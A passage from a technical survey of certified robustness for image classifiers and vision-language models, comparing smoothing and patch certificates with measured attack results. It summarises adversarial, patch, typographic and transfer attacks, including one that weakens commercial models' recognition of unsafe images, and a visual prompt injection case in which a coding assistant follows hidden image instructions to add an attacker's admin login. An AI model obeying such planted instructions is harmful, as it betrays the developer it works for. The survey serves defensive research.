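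*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) also allows noise that is not independent between pixels. For a guarantee to hold for every classifier, noisy copies of an image must be hard to tell apart from noisy copies of any permitted alteration. An ℓ∞ budget permits long shifts in at least d/2 perpendicular directions, and the noise has to mask all of them, so its variance per colour value must grow in proportion to d.

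Blum and colleagues conclude that dividing the ℓ2 radius by √d is almost the best that smoothing can do for ℓ∞. Their result concerns how the noise grows with image size, and the constants still leave considerable room for a better certificate. For a 75% to 25% vote at 8/255, their bound requires typical noise of only 0.61 per value, compared with 18 for the Gaussian certificate.

Noise shaped like the ℓ∞ cube does much worse than Gaussian noise. Kumar and colleagues show that drawing each value's noise uniformly from a fixed range makes the largest certifiable ℓ∞ radius shrink as 1/d instead of 1/√d. Shifting every value slightly leaves very little overlap between the old and new cubes of possible noisy images. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the shape of the noise also hardly affected the classifier's accuracy at a given σ, so changing the shape would not help the classifier tolerate stronger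 noise.

The ℓ∞ certified radius can stay the same as resolution increases, because larger images tolerate proportionally more noise and the ℓ2 radius can therefore grow as fast as √d. The limits also apply only to proofs that treat the classifier as unknown, and they do not show that a smoothed model is weak against ℓ∞ attacks.

### Feature-Space Smoothing under attack

Feature-Space Smoothing bounds how far the encoder's features can change direction, and attacks on it showed a very wide gap between certified and measured robustness. Xia and colleagues attacked smoothed CLIP features with PGD and APGD. They counted an image's features as surviving the attack if their cosine similarity with the clean features stayed at 0.5 or more, the same limit that defines the certified feature radius.

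At σ = 0.5, the method certified 37.2% of the images against an ℓ2 change of 0.5, and 0.8% against a change of 0.75. Under the stronger attack, 98% survived a change of size 2, and 5.4% survived a change of size 8. The share that would survive every change of size 2 could therefore be anywhere from almost zero to 98%.

A loose bound explains at least part of this gap. At σ = 0.5, certifying a change of size 0.75 requires an average cosine under noise of at least 0.97, and certifying a change of size 2 requires at least 0.999997. No useful encoder gives features that stable under noise this strong, so the lack of certificates at size 2 is not evidence of whether these features are robust.

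A hypothetical encoder shows how loose the bound can be. Suppose its features turn at a steady rate as the image moves in one direction and do not change in any other. If the average cosine under noise is 0.9 at σ = 0.5, the certified radius is 0.49, but an attacker has to move the image by 1.14 to push the cosine below 0.5. Now suppose the features respond equally to 100 independent directions. The noise acts on all of them at once, so for the same average cosine, each direction can have only a tenth of the effect. An attacker has only a limited total distance to move the image, and now needs about 11. The certified radius is still 0.49, so it understates the true radius by a factor of more than 20 even though the attack is perfect.

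A weak attack could explain the rest of the gap. The search found many harmful changes at size 8, so its gradients were of some use, but it may have missed rarer ones at size 2, for instance by averaging its gradients over too few noisy copies, as in the early tests of purifiers. Repeating the attack at size 2 with more noisy copies, more steps and several restarts would separate the two explanations. If the survival rate stayed near 98%, the loose bound would account for nearly all of the gap at that size, whereas a sharp fall would mean that much of the apparent robustness came from the attack's weakness.

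### A classification test that missed the decision

Xia and colleagues also measured classification accuracy under attack on 50 ImageNet classes. Accuracy stayed near 86%, about the same as on clean images, for changes up to an ℓ2 size of 16, even though most features had already failed at size 8. By comparison, ordinary CLIP scored zero on ImageNet in an earlier test with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, which has an ℓ2 size of 6.1 on a 224×224 image.

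The likely reason is that the attack tried to move the features away from the clean ones, not to change the class. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.9 to its own class vector and 0.1 to the closest rival. An attack could turn the features towards a direction at right angles to every class vector until their cosine with the original is only 0.4. The two similarities would fall to 0.36 and 0.04, so the features would fail the test but the class would stay the same. Many such directions exist because 50 class vectors span at most 50 of the several hundred dimensions in CLIP's feature space.

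The extra layer that Xia and colleagues trained for classification may also discard much of what the attack changed. In either case, the 86% is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, and probably a very loose one. The certificate guarantees 50.0% accuracy at a radius of 1.0, which leaves about 36% of the images undecided, and it guarantees nothing at a size of 16.

In a stronger test, the testers would raise a rival class's score relative to the correct class's, computing the gradient through the denoiser, the encoder, the mapper and the extra layer together. They would try the closest rival classes one at a time, because the easiest class to reach differs between images. They would average each gradient over many noisy copies, then evaluate the final image with fresh noise. They could also keep raising the perturbation budget until accuracy approaches zero. An attack that still fails at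 very large budgets is broken, because an attacker with no limit can replace the picture with one from another class.

### Captions at 90 times the certified radius

The most impressive results concern LLaVA's written answers. Xia and colleagues used three targeted attacks, M-Attack, FOA and AttackVLM, with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, to try to make LLaVA describe an altered image as a different picture. The smoothed encoder used σ = 0.25 and averaged over eight noisy copies. A language model compared each answer with LLaVA's original caption for the clean image and its caption for the target picture.

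For each attack, the table shows the share of 100 images with a correct caption, then the share on which the attack succeeded.

| Encoder | M-Attack | FOA | AttackVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 1% / 93% | 1% / 94% | 3% / 88% |
| Ordinary CLIP, smoothed | 63% / 3% | 65% / 6% | 71% / 4% |
| FARE | 44% / 24% | 19% / 51% | 18% / 44% |
| FARE, smoothed | 64% / 10% | 43% / 14% | 52% / 7% |
| TeCoA | 51% / 16% | 21% / 37% | 17% / 43% |
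| TeCoA, smoothed | 61% / 17% | 39% / 10% | 38% / 14% |

Smoothing nearly eliminated the targeted captions for ordinary CLIP, but LLaVA did not always describe the picture correctly. Under M-Attack, at least a third of LLaVA's captions matched neither the original nor the target. With only 100 images, an observed attack success rate of 3% is compatible with a true rate of 8%.

Smoothing helped the adversarially trained encoders in every case except TeCoA under M-Attack, where the success rate stayed about the same. The gains came even though Xia and colleagues had trained the booster (the added denoiser and mapper) only on the ordinary encoder. The scoring may slightly favour ordinary CLIP, because LLaVA used that encoder to generate the reference captions.

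The certificate does not imply any of this. The attack could change every pixel value by up to 16/255, which on a 224×224 image allows an ℓ2 distance of 24.3. That is about 91 times the average certified feature radius for CLIP at σ = 0.25, which was 0.267. If the attacker can change a 336×336 image, the factor is 137. Both factors assume that the radius refers to pixel values from 0 to 1, and they are almost four times as large if it refers to values after CLIP's preprocessing. The theorem gives no bound on the features at such distances.

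The low success rates are therefore experimental results, like those for FARE or DiffPure, and a better attack could overturn them. The attackers had full access to the encoder and the booster, so this test was stricter than most tests of purifiers. However, the attacks ran in their original configurations, which their developers had chosen without this defence in mind. They also targeted the encoder's features, whereas an attack through the whole model would directly raise the probability of the target caption, averaged over the noise.

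Noise alone provided most of the protection. In a test where LLaVA had to choose among ten kinds of animals and one false target, the FOA attack reduced accuracy to 3.8%. Smoothing without the booster raised it to 70.4%, and adding the booster raised it to 87.2%. Malik and colleagues had seen a similar effect with random noise, but did not claim that it would hold against a fully adaptive attacker.

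Doubling the budget to 32/255 changed the ranking of the defences. The table gives LLaVA's accuracy on the same ten classes under FOA, then the attack's success rate.

| Encoder | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 3.8% / 81.0% | 3.6% / 78.6% |
| Ordinary CLIP, smoothed | 87.2% / 0.2% | 35.2% / 24.2% |
| FARE | 24.8% / 39.8% | 10.4% / 64.2% |
| FARE, smoothed | 66.2% / 1.0% | 48.4% / 19.2% |
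| TeCoA | 29.0% / 20.0% | 12.0% / 29.6% |
| TeCoA, smoothed | 58.8% / 0.8% | 32.0% / 9.6% |

Smoothed CLIP lost 52 points, while smoothed FARE lost 18 and became the most accurate. Adversarial training and smoothing seem to complement each other at this budget, unlike adversarial training and purification in the tests above. The attack succeeded slightly less often against ordinary CLIP with the larger budget, another sign that it missed the worst case.

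On multiple-choice science questions, where the attacker tried to make LLaVA answer "None of the above", smoothing reduced the success rate of M-Attack from 28% to zero. Accuracy rose from 31% to 47%, close to the clean level of 54%. (The prompt told the model to choose "None of the above" when the picture was unclear, so some of the original successes may reflect a degraded image more than a precise attack.)

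Using more than eight copies would not have helped much. Under M-Attack, the average cosine similarity between attacked and clean features was 0.45 with one copy, 0.59 with eight and 0.61 with 64. With 64 copies, each caption took about four seconds.

### What has to match in deployment

A certificate describes one particular procedure. A deployed system has the guarantee only if it carries out that procedure:

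- The system has to answer with the smoothed model. If a developer certifies an image with 10,000 noisy copies but then answers from a single clean copy to save time, the certificate does not cover that answer.
- The noise level σ, the preprocessing, the weights and the prompt have to be the same as during certification. Compressing the weights to run the model faster creates a new base classifier, with new vote shares.
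- There have to be enough copies. At a 0.1% chance of error, eight unanimous votes only prove a share of at least 42%, which is not a majority. For the average feature score, the simplest bound subtracts 0.66 with eight copies and 0.02 with 10,000.
- The radius has to come from a lower confidence bound, not from the observed share or average.

The mathematics also assumes exact numbers, but computers round them. Cullen and colleagues point to differential privacy, which protects personal data by adding noise to statistics. Researchers in that field examined how the software would run in practice, found rounding problems, and developed floating-point attacks, which exploit the way computers store fractions.

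The same problem can arise in smoothing. Suppose a program can only draw noise in multiples of 0.01, and an attacker changes one pixel value from 0.500 to 0.503. Every noisy copy of the original value has a zero in the third decimal place, and no noisy copy of the altered value does, so a classifier that reads that digit could output "dog" for one set and "cat" for the other. With exact Gaussian noise at σ = 0.5, the two sets would be almost indistinguishable. The actual floating-point grid is much finer, and an ordinary network is unlikely to depend on it, but the theorem is supposed to hold for every classifier, and it fails for this one. A sound implementation could draw the noise on the same grid as the pixel values and use a proof for that discrete noise.

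Rounding can also corrupt the radius. When 100,000 copies all get the same label, the lower bound on the vote share is 0.99993. A program that stored this in a 16-bit floating-point format would round it to 1 and report an infinite radius, when the correct radius at σ = 0.5 is 1.91. More precise formats make such errors far smaller, but a program has to round towards a smaller radius at every step to rule out an overestimate, as Delattre and colleagues do.

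Sampling errors occur even when the software is correct. One oversized certificate in 1,000 hardly affects the reported accuracy, but it matters to an attacker who can look for the affected images.

### Are certificates worth having?

Cullen and colleagues do not dispute the theorems behind certified robustness, but in *Position* they argue that it does not yet amount to security and may give users a false sense of security. In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) argue that certificates are the way to end the long contest between new attacks and new defences.

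DiffPure's measured accuracy fell sharply as attacks improved, which supports the case for certificates. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues published a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, and that figure does not depend on the strength of later attacks.

Mangal and colleagues prove that certified accuracy is also a lower bound for new images, as long as the images come from the same source as the test set, no permitted change alters the true label, and the test set is large enough. For example, certified accuracy of 54.3% on 1,000 photographs guarantees at least 50.4% on new ones, with 95% confidence.

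A system can also check each input as it arrives and answer only if it finds a certificate. Mangal and colleagues prove that an attacker within the radius cannot have changed any answer that passes this check. Cullen and colleagues object that attacked images can have certificates too. Both claims are correct, because only the first assumes that the attacker stays within the radius. Operators of deployed systems rarely have independent evidence for that assumption, so Cullen and colleagues' objection is the most serious one in practice.

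Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help attackers by showing them the radius within which no change can succeed, so that they can search outside it. They recommend sharing the radii only with trusted users. This makes sense for a system that attackers can only query, but an attacker with a copy of the model can compute the radii anyway.

Their objection that many radii are too small to cover every invisible change agrees with the conversion above, where a radius of 0.5 did not cover a change of one step in every colour value. They acknowledge that a small guarantee may be better than none, but expect the word "guarantee" to make users neglect other protections. They support this prediction mainly by analogy with differential privacy, where companies can use formal guarantees as advertising.

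The computation that smoothing requires further limits its practical value. Mangal and colleagues themselves consider it too computationally demanding for checking inputs as they arrive, and they favour networks built for verification, which need no sampling. They cite a proof that if images of different classes are far enough apart, some function is accurate, robust and easy to certify. The proof does not show that training can find this function, and approximating it may take a larger network than robustness alone would.

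Certificates and attacks are therefore useful at different budgets. For a 224×224 image, smoothing can prove robustness to changes of about 1/255 per colour value or less. None of the smoothing certificates described above for ImageNet photographs or VLMs covers a change of 8/255 to every value. At that budget, the only evidence of robustness is that attacks have failed, and its strength depends on how thorough those attacks were.

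## Which attacks do these guarantees leave out?

Most of the certificates described so far cover small changes to pixel values, and most of the tests used small changes too. An attacker who can put a sticker on an object, write a word on a wall or change the lighting does not have to keep the changes small. Separate certificates exist for patches, including a version for robots. Pixel certificates do not help against written instructions, which a model can read correctly and then wrongly follow.

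### Visible patches

NVIDIA points out that attackers rarely control every pixel of an image. They may control only part of it, such as a sticker in view of a camera or a banner advertisement in a screenshot that an agent reads, but they can change that part as much as they like. The company's researchers computed a patch for their traffic-light picture, but found such simple patches too brittle to work as real stickers, because they must be placed exactly to the pixel and shadows or camera noise can spoil the effect. Patches designed for many positions and lighting conditions are more reliable.

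An ℓ2 certificate gives almost no protection against patches. Turning a single pixel from black to white changes the image by √3, or about 1.7, in ℓ2 norm, which is already outside a certified radius of 0.5. Replacing a patch of 38×38 pixels can change it by up to 66, more than 20 times the largest radius in the ImageNet comparison above. For purifiers, the closest test is the one with visibly altered product photos on shop pages. The studies of FARE and similar encoders described above report no figures for patches.

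MMCert, the vote over random fragments, does cover arbitrary changes to a few pixels. But a 38×38 patch contains 1,444 pixels, and a random fragment of a 224×224 image will avoid all of them more than half the time only if the fragment has at most 23 pixels. Few models could recognize anything from 23 pixels. Patch certificates do better because they use the fact that the changed pixels are grouped together.

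### How a patch certificate works

The defender prepares a set of masks, each of which blanks out a square of the image, so that any patch up to a certain size lies completely under at least one mask. Masks 75 pixels wide, placed every 38 pixels, cover every patch up to 38 pixels wide. For a classifier, the procedure is then:

1. Blank out one square and classify the image.
2. Keep that mask, add each mask in the set in turn, and classify the image again each time.
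3. If all these answers agree, return the answer with a certificate. Otherwise, start again with another square.

One of the added masks hides the patch, wherever it is, so the model's answer with that mask in place cannot depend on the patch. The procedure returns an answer that agrees with that one. If the model classifies the clean image correctly under every pair of masks, no patch of the permitted size can make the procedure return a wrong answer, even if the attacker knows everything about the defence and prints anything on the patch. The guarantee does not include a change of one step in every pixel, because no mask covers the whole image.

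*CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) extended this idea from the earlier PatchCleanser to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Two slightly different movements may be equally good, so the team measured how much each pair of masks normally changes the movement and accepted deviations up to a multiple of that amount. An episode counts as certified if the robot completes its task and every decision on the way passes the check.

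The table gives averages over four sets of simulated tasks. The texture attacks alter an object's surface instead of adding a patch.

| Model | Patch: completed | Patch: certified | Texture: completed | Texture: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, fine-tuned with masks | 94.0% | 82.5% | 70.3% | 56.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0% | 94.0% | 78.0% | 76.8% |
| π0 | 83.5% | 61.8% | 84.0% | 62.5% |
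| π0.5 | 90.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% | 88.5% |

The program ran its checks on images with these particular patches, and a different patch could make more checks fail. The certified figures are therefore not lower bounds for every attack, unlike certified accuracy for a classifier. The figures are also surprisingly high. Lu and colleagues chose a tolerance that should let roughly half of unattacked episodes pass, yet up to 94% of attacked ones passed. This may be because they set the tolerance using only a few episodes, or episodes that were harder than the test ones.

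The certificate guarantees that each movement is close to one the model would have chosen with the patch hidden. It guarantees a completed task only if such movements always lead to success, which is a separate assumption. The guarantee also requires the patch to stay within the permitted size in every camera image, but a sticker looks larger as the camera on the robot's wrist approaches it.

On a real robot, π0.5 completed nine of ten trials without a patch, four with a patch and no defence, and six with a patch and the defence. Three of those six were certified. With only ten trials per condition, the difference between four and six successes could be due to chance. The method is also slow, because with 64 masks each decision takes at least 65 runs of the model and can take more than 4,000.

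When an MLLM describes images in free text, the defender needs a rule for when two answers agree, as in smoothing. Masks also fail when a small part of the picture determines the answer. For example, if the question is about the text on a road sign, some mask will cover the sign.

### Natural-looking changes and certificates for wrong answers

Brightening a 224×224 image by 5% of the full range has an ℓ2 size of 19.4, although many people would not notice it. A slight rotation changes the pixels along every edge. Attackers had used rotations, shifts and colour changes before Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) attacked certificates in *Breaking certified defenses*.

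The studies of the three defences described above report no figures for rotations, and the results for other natural or smooth changes are poor. FARE performed worse than ordinary CLIP on most of the corruptions that Malik and colleagues tested. Kassis and colleagues used smooth perturbations to defeat both DiffPure and an adversarially trained classifier almost completely.

An attacker can also change an image enough that it gets a valid certificate for a wrong answer. Ghiasi and colleagues searched for such images, using penalties to keep the changes smooth and the colours balanced. The search also favoured images whose noisy copies nearly all got the same wrong label, because this agreement produces a large certified radius. In one example, the smoothed classifier labelled a black swan a hook and certified that label.

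The attack found a certified wrong answer for every targeted image on which the classifier had not abstained. A more restricted version, which could only lighten or darken pixels, succeeded on 98.5%. The table compares the average certified radii.

| Dataset | Noise σ | Natural images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
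| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, attacked images got larger radii on average than natural ones, so anyone who took a large radius as a sign of a correct answer would trust the attacked images more. This was not the case on ImageNet at σ = 0.5 and 1.0, although the paper reports larger average radii for attacked images across the various noise levels. The ImageNet search tried only ten wrong classes per image to save computation, so a fuller search might have found larger radii. Even at these two noise levels, the radii of attacked and natural images overlap too much to detect attacks reliably.

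All of these certificates are true, since no change smaller than the radius would alter the wrong answer.

Certificates can also make an attacker's search easier. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen et al., 2023) describes an attack that uses the certified radius to decide how far to move. The paper reports that this attack found the smallest perturbation 74% more often than comparable attacks, and that its median perturbation was more than 10% smaller.

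### Misleading words in the scene

CLIP learned from images with captions, and captions often repeat words that appear in the picture. It therefore learned to read as well as to recognize objects, and the two abilities interfere. If someone puts a note saying "cat" next to a dog, CLIP may classify the photograph as a cat. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to entanglement between the shapes of words and the shapes of objects. *Dyslexify* (2025) lists consequences that researchers have found in larger models, including wrong answers, bypassed safety filters and agents diverted from their goals.

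None of the tests of FARE, DiffPure or smoothing described above used misleading words, but these methods are unlikely to stop such attacks. If the note makes the original CLIP's features match "cat", a perfect FARE encoder will reproduce those features, even under a small perturbation. Smoothing has the same weakness, since it certifies whichever label wins the vote.

Robust encoders read text less accurately than ordinary ones, so written words might mislead them less often, but many users need models that can read. Purification can also impair reading. LLaVA answered only 20.9% of TextVQA questions correctly on clean photographs processed with DiffPure, and *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* suggests that purifiers smooth away or distort the fine detail needed to answer such questions. A large, clear sign would probably survive purification,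 because the diffusion model would treat it as an ordinary part of a photograph.

Some defences deal directly with misleading words in images. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes PAINT, which fine-tunes CLIP on artificial images containing such words and then mixes the new weights with the old ones. The same approach could add patches, rotations and colour shifts to the training attacks. The min-max objective would then cover more kinds of change, but still only those included in it.

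Liu and colleagues instead look for the attention heads in the encoder that carry written text and suppress them when the model runs. Across five versions of CLIP and four tests with misleading words, this improved results by up to 46.9% and reduced accuracy in general image perception by at most 1%. The earlier *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reports substantial gains from similar interventions when the encoder is part of a larger model that answers questions. These methods may make a model much worse at reading even if it still recognizes objects almost as well, so they suit a model that sorts photographs better than one that reads invoices.

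### Instructions that a model reads correctly

The attacks above make the model misjudge the image. An instruction written in the image can work even if the model transcribes every word correctly, because the mistake is to treat the words as a command from the user. Defences in this field are meant to preserve the correct reading of an image, which in this case helps the attack. A more robust encoder passes the instruction on more reliably, and a certificate for the resulting action would guarantee that small pixel changes cannot prevent it.

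Davison (2026), in *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails*, describes an example from the security company DeepKeep in which a developer asked a coding assistant to add a basic information page to a website. Following instructions in an image from a public code repository, which a person would easily overlook, the assistant also added a login system that gave the attacker administrator access. DeepKeep says that GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 were susceptible and that it informed OpenAI and Anthropic. The article gives no success rates, and DeepKeep has a commercial interest in the problem, so the example shows at most that such an attack can work.

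*Localize and Neutralize* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes instructions injected into an image through visible text or layout from those injected through small perturbations, which leave the image looking normal. The three defences can help against perturbations, as a web-trained robust encoder did in the targeted tests by Malik and colleagues. Zhang, Ma and colleagues found that a perturbation attack depends on only a few image tokens. Their defence estimates how strongly each token influences the start of the answer and blanks out the most influential ones. They report that it reduced the success rate of perturbation attacks to near zero in tests that included fixed and moving patches.

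Visible text is harder to filter out because a user may want the model to read it, so a filter would have to judge what the words are for. Smoothing over text is not an easy solution either. Seferis and colleagues call choosing a suitable distribution of "noisy prompts" an open problem, and the hybrid certificate for memes covered only about three added tokens.

An attacker can also divide the content among several images, so that each is harmless alone. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025) studies misleading words in sets of images. The closest certified result above is MMCert's test on video clips, where the attacker replaced a few frames and the rest still showed the right emotion. That result does not apply to a message split across images. If the attacker supplies all the images, there are no unaltered ones to outvote them. Separate certificates for each image also do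 not combine into a guarantee for the whole set, just as separate certificates for image and text do not cover the two together.

Developers can still limit the damage from attacks that these guarantees leave out. NVIDIA advises them to consider how the rest of a system handles unexpected output, and recommends input and output checks as well as separate safety controls. A coding assistant that cannot create administrator accounts without a person's approval is safer whether the attacker used a perturbation, a patch or plain text. Such limits do not help when the system must be free to take the harmful action. A self-driving car must be able to proceed through traffic lights, so no permission rule can replace recognizing the signal correctly.

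### Attacks on closed commercial models

In a transfer attack on a commercial model, the attacker makes small pixel changes to a picture until open encoders such as CLIP give it features similar to those of a different picture, then shows it to the commercial model. The results for open models do not carry over to commercial models, because outsiders cannot tell which encoder or defence a commercial model has.

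*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced M-Attack, which Xia and colleagues later used against smoothed encoders. With a budget of 16/255, the attack succeeded on 95% of 100 images against GPT-4o, 78% against Gemini 2.0 and 29% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At 8/255, it succeeded on 82%, 46% and 5%. A language model compared the description of the altered image with that of the target picture, and any similarity above 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 counted as a success.

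Later studies usually require 0.5. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, measured M-Attack again by this stricter rule and compared it with their own O-Attack, which uses the same three open encoders:

| Model | M-Attack, 16/255 | O-Attack, 8/255 | O-Attack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.1% | 52.0% | 77.2% |
| Claude 4.6 | 42.8% | 40.0% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 38.2% | 53.0% | 80.9% |

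The stricter rule explains part of the drop in the M-Attack figures since GPT-4o, so those figures alone may overstate how much more resistant OpenAI's models have become. O-Attack shows that such figures are weak evidence of worst-case robustness.

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, tested newer models in August 2026, using 1,000 pairs of pictures and a budget of 16/255. Their attack succeeded on 61.4% of pairs with GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 69.6% with GPT-5.5; 75.6% with Claude Opus 5, down from 82.2% with Claude Opus 4.8; and 81.2% with Gemini 3.7 Flash, up from 77.6% with Gemini 3.5 Flash. The newer OpenAI and Anthropic models resisted the attack slightly better, but the team had tuned it on the older models.

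An attack can count as a "success" on a loose match. When *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) required a similarity of 0.9, its attack succeeded on only 3.3% of images with GPT-5.2 and 12.1% with Claude Opus 4.6. But the judging model does not seem to rate everything as similar, since one older attack averaged a 0.1% success rate under the 0.5 rule in Jia and colleagues' tests.

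Loose matches can still do damage. O-Attack lowered the share of unsafe pictures recognized as unsafe from 76.3% to 9.1% for GPT-5.5 and from 65.7% to 1.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. More reasoning did not reliably help. With GPT-5.5, the attack succeeded on 64% of images without reasoning and 70% with high reasoning effort. Li and colleagues suggested in 2025 that similar results occur because reasoning takes place in text, after the same vision components have processed the picture. The attacks also work without special access. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows the ordinary browser versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 describing an altered panda as a dog.

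Simple image cleaning helps only somewhat. Jia and colleagues tried six cleaning methods on images for six commercial models. The attack's average success rate fell from 85.5% without cleaning to 80.3% after JPEG compression and 58.7% after the best method, a learned purifier called DISCO. They did not test DiffPure or an adversarially trained encoder.

None of these studies identifies the defences inside the commercial models. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) mentions undisclosed architectures and implicit safety mechanisms, and Li and colleagues also mention private training data and undisclosed fine-tuning goals. The high success rates suggest that the models share weaknesses with ordinary CLIP. Images built against ordinary CLIP hardly affected the FARE model in the tests above, so a commercial model with comparable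 protection should have resisted better, unless the newer attacks also transfer to such encoders.

Customers could obtain a smoothing certificate for a yes-or-no question without the company's help, because smoothing such a question needs only the model's answers. They would have to pay to run the model on every noisy copy of the input, and the certificate would no longer apply once the company changed the model.
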